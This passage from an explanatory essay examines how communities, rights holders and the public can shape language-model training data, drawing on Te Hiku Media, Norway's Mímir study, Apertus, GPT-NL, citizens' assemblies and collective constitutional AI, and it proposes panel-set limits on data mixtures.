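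A company that finds Māori speech elsewhere on the web doesn't need the Kaitiakitanga licence. Te Hiku's page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to its critique of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recognition model, which Te Hiku calls "another case study in Colonisation". The licence protects recordings that Te Hiku holds, but gives Māori speakers no influence over how a general model learns their language. It may make such models worse at Māori by keeping good recordings out of their training data. Te Hiku accepts that drawback because it wants the benefits of the technology to go to the people who supplied the speech.

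Te Hiku has also shown that a small organisation can build a useful model with data it controls. By December 2025, its Māori speech-to-text system was over 90% accurate, according to the notes to *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), Something for the People's interview with its chief executive. Other Māori groups now want control of the computers as well as the data. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a network on which Māori organisations can store data independently of government. The data in these projects would not be enough to train a large general-purpose model, which needs far more text than any one community holds.

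### What copyrighted text added in Norway

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if AI developers used their material. The culture ministry told the National Library to measure what the material was worth to a model. The ministry could then use the results to design a payment scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Mímir project obtained the rights holders' consent and trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each. The training took 270,000 chip-hours.

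The team compared a base dataset of 40 billion words with an extended one of 82 billion. The extended set added 26 billion words of books and newspapers that publishers controlled. Much of the other new text was in foreign languages, because the team kept the same balance between languages. The team also trained the finished base model further on particular kinds of copyrighted text. The scores come from 28 tasks, including translation, reading comprehension and factual questions.

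| Text added | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Extended dataset | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Every model below the first row was trained for 10,000 steps beyond the base model's 64,000, so the extra training may explain part of the gains. Fiction lowered the average score despite the extra steps, though it made the model's writing more varied. A scheme that paid by these scores would reward newspapers and give novelists nothing. But the tests did not include writing a story, and the researchers call for tests of creative writing and understanding of plot. The ministry therefore could not decide what novels are worth from these results alone.

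When the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, the copyrighted text made very little difference. Mistral 7B may already have had so much training that further text added little, or its developer may have already used similar Norwegian material. The researchers could not tell because the developer had not disclosed its data, which left the government unsure how much Norwegian books and newspapers contribute to AI.

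The team had planned to release the base models, which it had trained without the publishers' books and newspapers in the extended set. After the results came out, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering other newspaper text in the base data. The team removed about a billion words, 2.5% of the base data, and trained new models that performed about as well. A similar demand from every newspaper might have reduced performance much more. Ordinary readers, who might have wanted a better Norwegian model, had no part in the negotiation.

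### Apertus and its opt-outs

Public money doesn't guarantee that the public chooses the data. The researchers who built Apertus, the open Swiss model, published their methods but chose the data mixture themselves. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, describes training on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the mixture in languages other than English. That share reflects a judgement about whom the model should serve, and citizens could have had a view on it.

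If a website owner's robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the team also removed the site's pages from earlier crawls. An owner who had never thought about AI in 2019 could therefore still withdraw pages that Common Crawl had saved that year. These opt-outs helped people who objected to training, but they gave people who wanted more text in their language no way to add it.

Other choices were much less suitable for a public vote. To compare English datasets, the team trained a small model further on several mixtures, most of which gave 30% of the weight to the dataset under test. The average score was 44.7% with the original mixture and 45.4% with the best alternative. Citizens probably wouldn't care much which mixture the researchers picked. The researchers also changed the mixture while the main model was training, as better filters became available, and extended the run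 from 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. A panel that met only at the start would have approved a plan that later changed.

The team did consult residents about post-training. It wrote a charter of 11 principles for handling controversial subjects and asked 163 people in Switzerland whether chatbots should follow them. Average agreement was 97.3%, or about 91% when neutral answers are included in the total. But the principles included giving clear answers and preventing harm, which few people would oppose, and respondents could not write alternatives. The team says it plans to open the charter to wider participation.

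By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus four million times, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, and the canton of Ticino had chosen it to translate administrative documents. In the team's tests of general language understanding, the largest version averaged 67.5%, almost the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, but it did much worse than similar open-weight models at programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at a Swiss company that uses Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

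Respect for opt-outs explains at most part of that gap, because the leading companies also have far more computing power and do much more post-training. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, told Swissinfo that full openness rules out some data and that this affects performance. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap, and the team plans version 2.0 for 2027. In the release announcement from CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, one of the project's leaders says that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

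### GPT-NL and its data owners

The developers of the Dutch model GPT-NL ask data owners before using their work, which gives the owners more power than Apertus does. Three public-sector organisations, including the research institute TNO, started the project in late 2023. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports a public budget of €13.5 million and a team of about 25.

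In July 2025, the members of the Dutch news publishers' association agreed to supply archives from more than 30 newspapers and other news titles to train GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) predicted that this would double the high-quality Dutch text available for training. The project could not afford to pay in advance, and instead promised data owners half of the revenue from commercial licences, according to its slides. If those licences earned €1 million in a year and 30 titles split the owners' half equally, each would get about €17,000.

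Some suppliers also influence the model itself. The Dutch national library, KB, supplied out-of-copyright text and in return received a say in the model's development. It has sat on the project's content board since 2024. This is a form of shared control, but it is open to institutions that have text to offer, not to individual readers or people whose dialect has no archive.

Owners can also leave, although the project can't retrain the model whenever one does. Their text stays in the current model, and they are still paid until a new version replaces it. This is more honest than promising deletion, and it gives the developer some reason not to delay the next version. Anyone can inspect part of the data, because the project has published the portion whose licences permit free reuse, as *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes.

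Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that the project gave up too much, because the EU's text and data mining rules would have let GPT-NL use most of the text it left out. The second part of the critique, Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, compares the scheme to a levy. Agreements like GPT-NL's bring in money only from developers that choose to sign them. A right to payment would also cover the large commercial models, but owners would lose the power to refuse. The choice between the two depends on whether an owner cares more about income or about keeping her work out of a model.

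GPT-NL's early results are modest. It beats GPT-3, a model from 2020, at summarising text. Five trials began in February 2026, including one on a virtual assistant that nearly 30 Dutch municipalities use, and the team planned a broader launch for the second half of the year. All five were for the project's own founders or the interior ministry, which also oversees the project, so they provide little evidence about whether other buyers would choose GPT-NL over a stronger commercial model.

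### Assemblies and surveys

Some groups have debated rules for training data without trying to build a model. Open Future's *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons* (2024) gathered more than 260 people online over five weeks to consider principles for regulating generative AI. Participants broadly supported the principles, and Open Future found consensus that governments should invest in public AI infrastructure and alternatives. Participants disagreed about regulation itself, splitting into groups that the organisers named Regulation Skeptics and Interventionists. The split was partly regional, with different attitudes prevailing in North America and Europe.

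People who attend such events are rarely typical of the public. An earlier assembly by Creative Commons, the organisation behind a family of free copyright licences, had 30 voting members, and its organisers warned that Americans and Europeans might be overrepresented. In 2026, an online assembly on AI and digital infrastructure by European Alternatives (2026) drew 303 people from 24 countries, of whom 54% were women, 31% were men and 14% were non-binary. Regulators can learn about arguments and disagreements they had missed from these meetings, but not what most Europeans want. No developer was bound by the results.

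A survey with a random sample would represent the public better, but the questions matter as much as the sample. The Swiss respondents agreed with nearly every principle because they didn't have to give anything up by agreeing. When the team made them rank the principles, they put verified facts and sound reasoning far ahead of the rest. Asking people whether companies should disclose their training data has the same weakness as asking whether chatbots should be accurate. A more useful survey would ask whether they would accept a slightly less capable model in exchange for leaving out personal forum posts. It could also ask whether they would rather see a list of sources or find out whether their own work was used.

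### Could Anthropic's method work for pretraining?

Anthropic's experiment with public input gave people a larger role than the Swiss survey did. It built on constitutional AI, a form of post-training in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. *C3AI* (2025) summarises the steps. Members of the public proposed rules for how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers chose proposals based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on those principles.

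The researchers still had considerable discretion. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) left out statements that had little support or that divided the main opinion groups. This prevents rules that only one camp likes, but it also removes the contested questions on which a public decision might matter most. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) concludes that the model trained on public principles performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own, but warns that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule.

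Proposing and voting could easily carry over to pretraining. People could suggest that a model should cover the history of small countries, or that nobody should train it on children's posts. Using the results to train a model would be much harder. In post-training, the developer can judge the model's answers directly against a sentence such as "be respectful", but a sentence about the history of small countries does not specify which pages to keep or how much weight to give them.

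The public's choice of pretraining data would also be harder to compare with the developer's. Anthropic could train two versions of the same pretrained model, but a company comparing two pretraining mixtures at full size would have to pay for its most expensive stage twice. Trials on small models would be cheaper but less reliable.

Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents, including stories about AI, to pretraining data. A developer could write similar stories to illustrate principles that the public, rather than the developer, had chosen. The public would then influence pretraining as well as post-training. Nobody knows whether this would work in a frontier model, and people would need to see some of the stories to judge whether they matched the principles.

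### Why the weights are hard to share

Even a modest training corpus involves far more choices than a panel could discuss. BigScience filtered its web text using seven measures, each set separately for 13 languages, for a total of 91 settings. Spending ten minutes on each of its 498 datasets would take a panel another 83 hours, about twice the working time of a six-day assembly. BigScience was able to make these choices because it divided the work among people who knew each language and who worked on it for months.

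People also can't see the effects of their choices until someone trains a model. Before Mímir, a Norwegian panel might reasonably have voted to include more novels because good writers seem likely to teach good Norwegian. The scores would have surprised the panel, which would then have had to pay for more training to find out whether the problem was the novels or overly narrow tests.

Timing is another problem. Commercial developers work quickly and keep adjusting their data, as the Apertus team did. They could not pause thousands of chips for several weeks while a citizens' assembly considered each change. A small standing group could respond faster, but its members would gradually become specialists and after a few years might resemble the company's staff more than the public.

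BigScience, Te Hiku and GPT-NL avoided these problems by asking people about things they already knew, such as which websites matter in their language or who should be allowed to use their recordings. A developer could do the same with a wider public.

### Decisions a panel could make

A panel that left the weights to engineers could still answer questions such as these.

| Question for the panel | What it would need from the engineers | Who should have the most say |
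|---|---|---|
| Which languages and subjects must the model handle well? | Current scores, and what an improvement in one would cost the others | A random sample of the public |
| Should the developer leave out some lawful material, such as old forum posts? | The amount of text, and results from trial models with and without it | People who wrote such material, alongside a random sample |
| Should a new opt-out also cover copies from earlier crawls? | The share of each language that would disappear | Website owners and speakers of the languages that would lose most |
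| How much of a dialect may a filter remove by mistake? | Error rates and examples of removed pages | Speakers of the dialect |
| What should data owners receive? | Expected revenue and the cost of payment | Owners and whoever funds the model |

Engineers already have a way to turn some of these answers into weights. The software that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 works within a limit on repetition, and the panel's decision could be another limit:

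minimise the average predicted error, with the error on the panel's chosen subject no higher than *L*

In the invented example used earlier to explain Ye and colleagues' formula, if a panel set *L* at 2.0 for code, the weight on code would have to be at least 23%. The panel would only have to discuss whether better results on code were worth somewhat worse results elsewhere, not the percentage itself.

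A limit on errors in Welsh would need a Welsh test, which Welsh speakers could help write. If the limits are too strict, there may be no mixture of training data that satisfies them all. The engineers would then have to ask the panel which limit to relax.

To make the decision binding, the developer would have to publish the limits before training and let an auditor test the finished model against them. The weights could stay confidential. If the model missed the limit for Welsh, the developer could add more Welsh text in midtraining, provided enough existed. This would cost far less than starting again.
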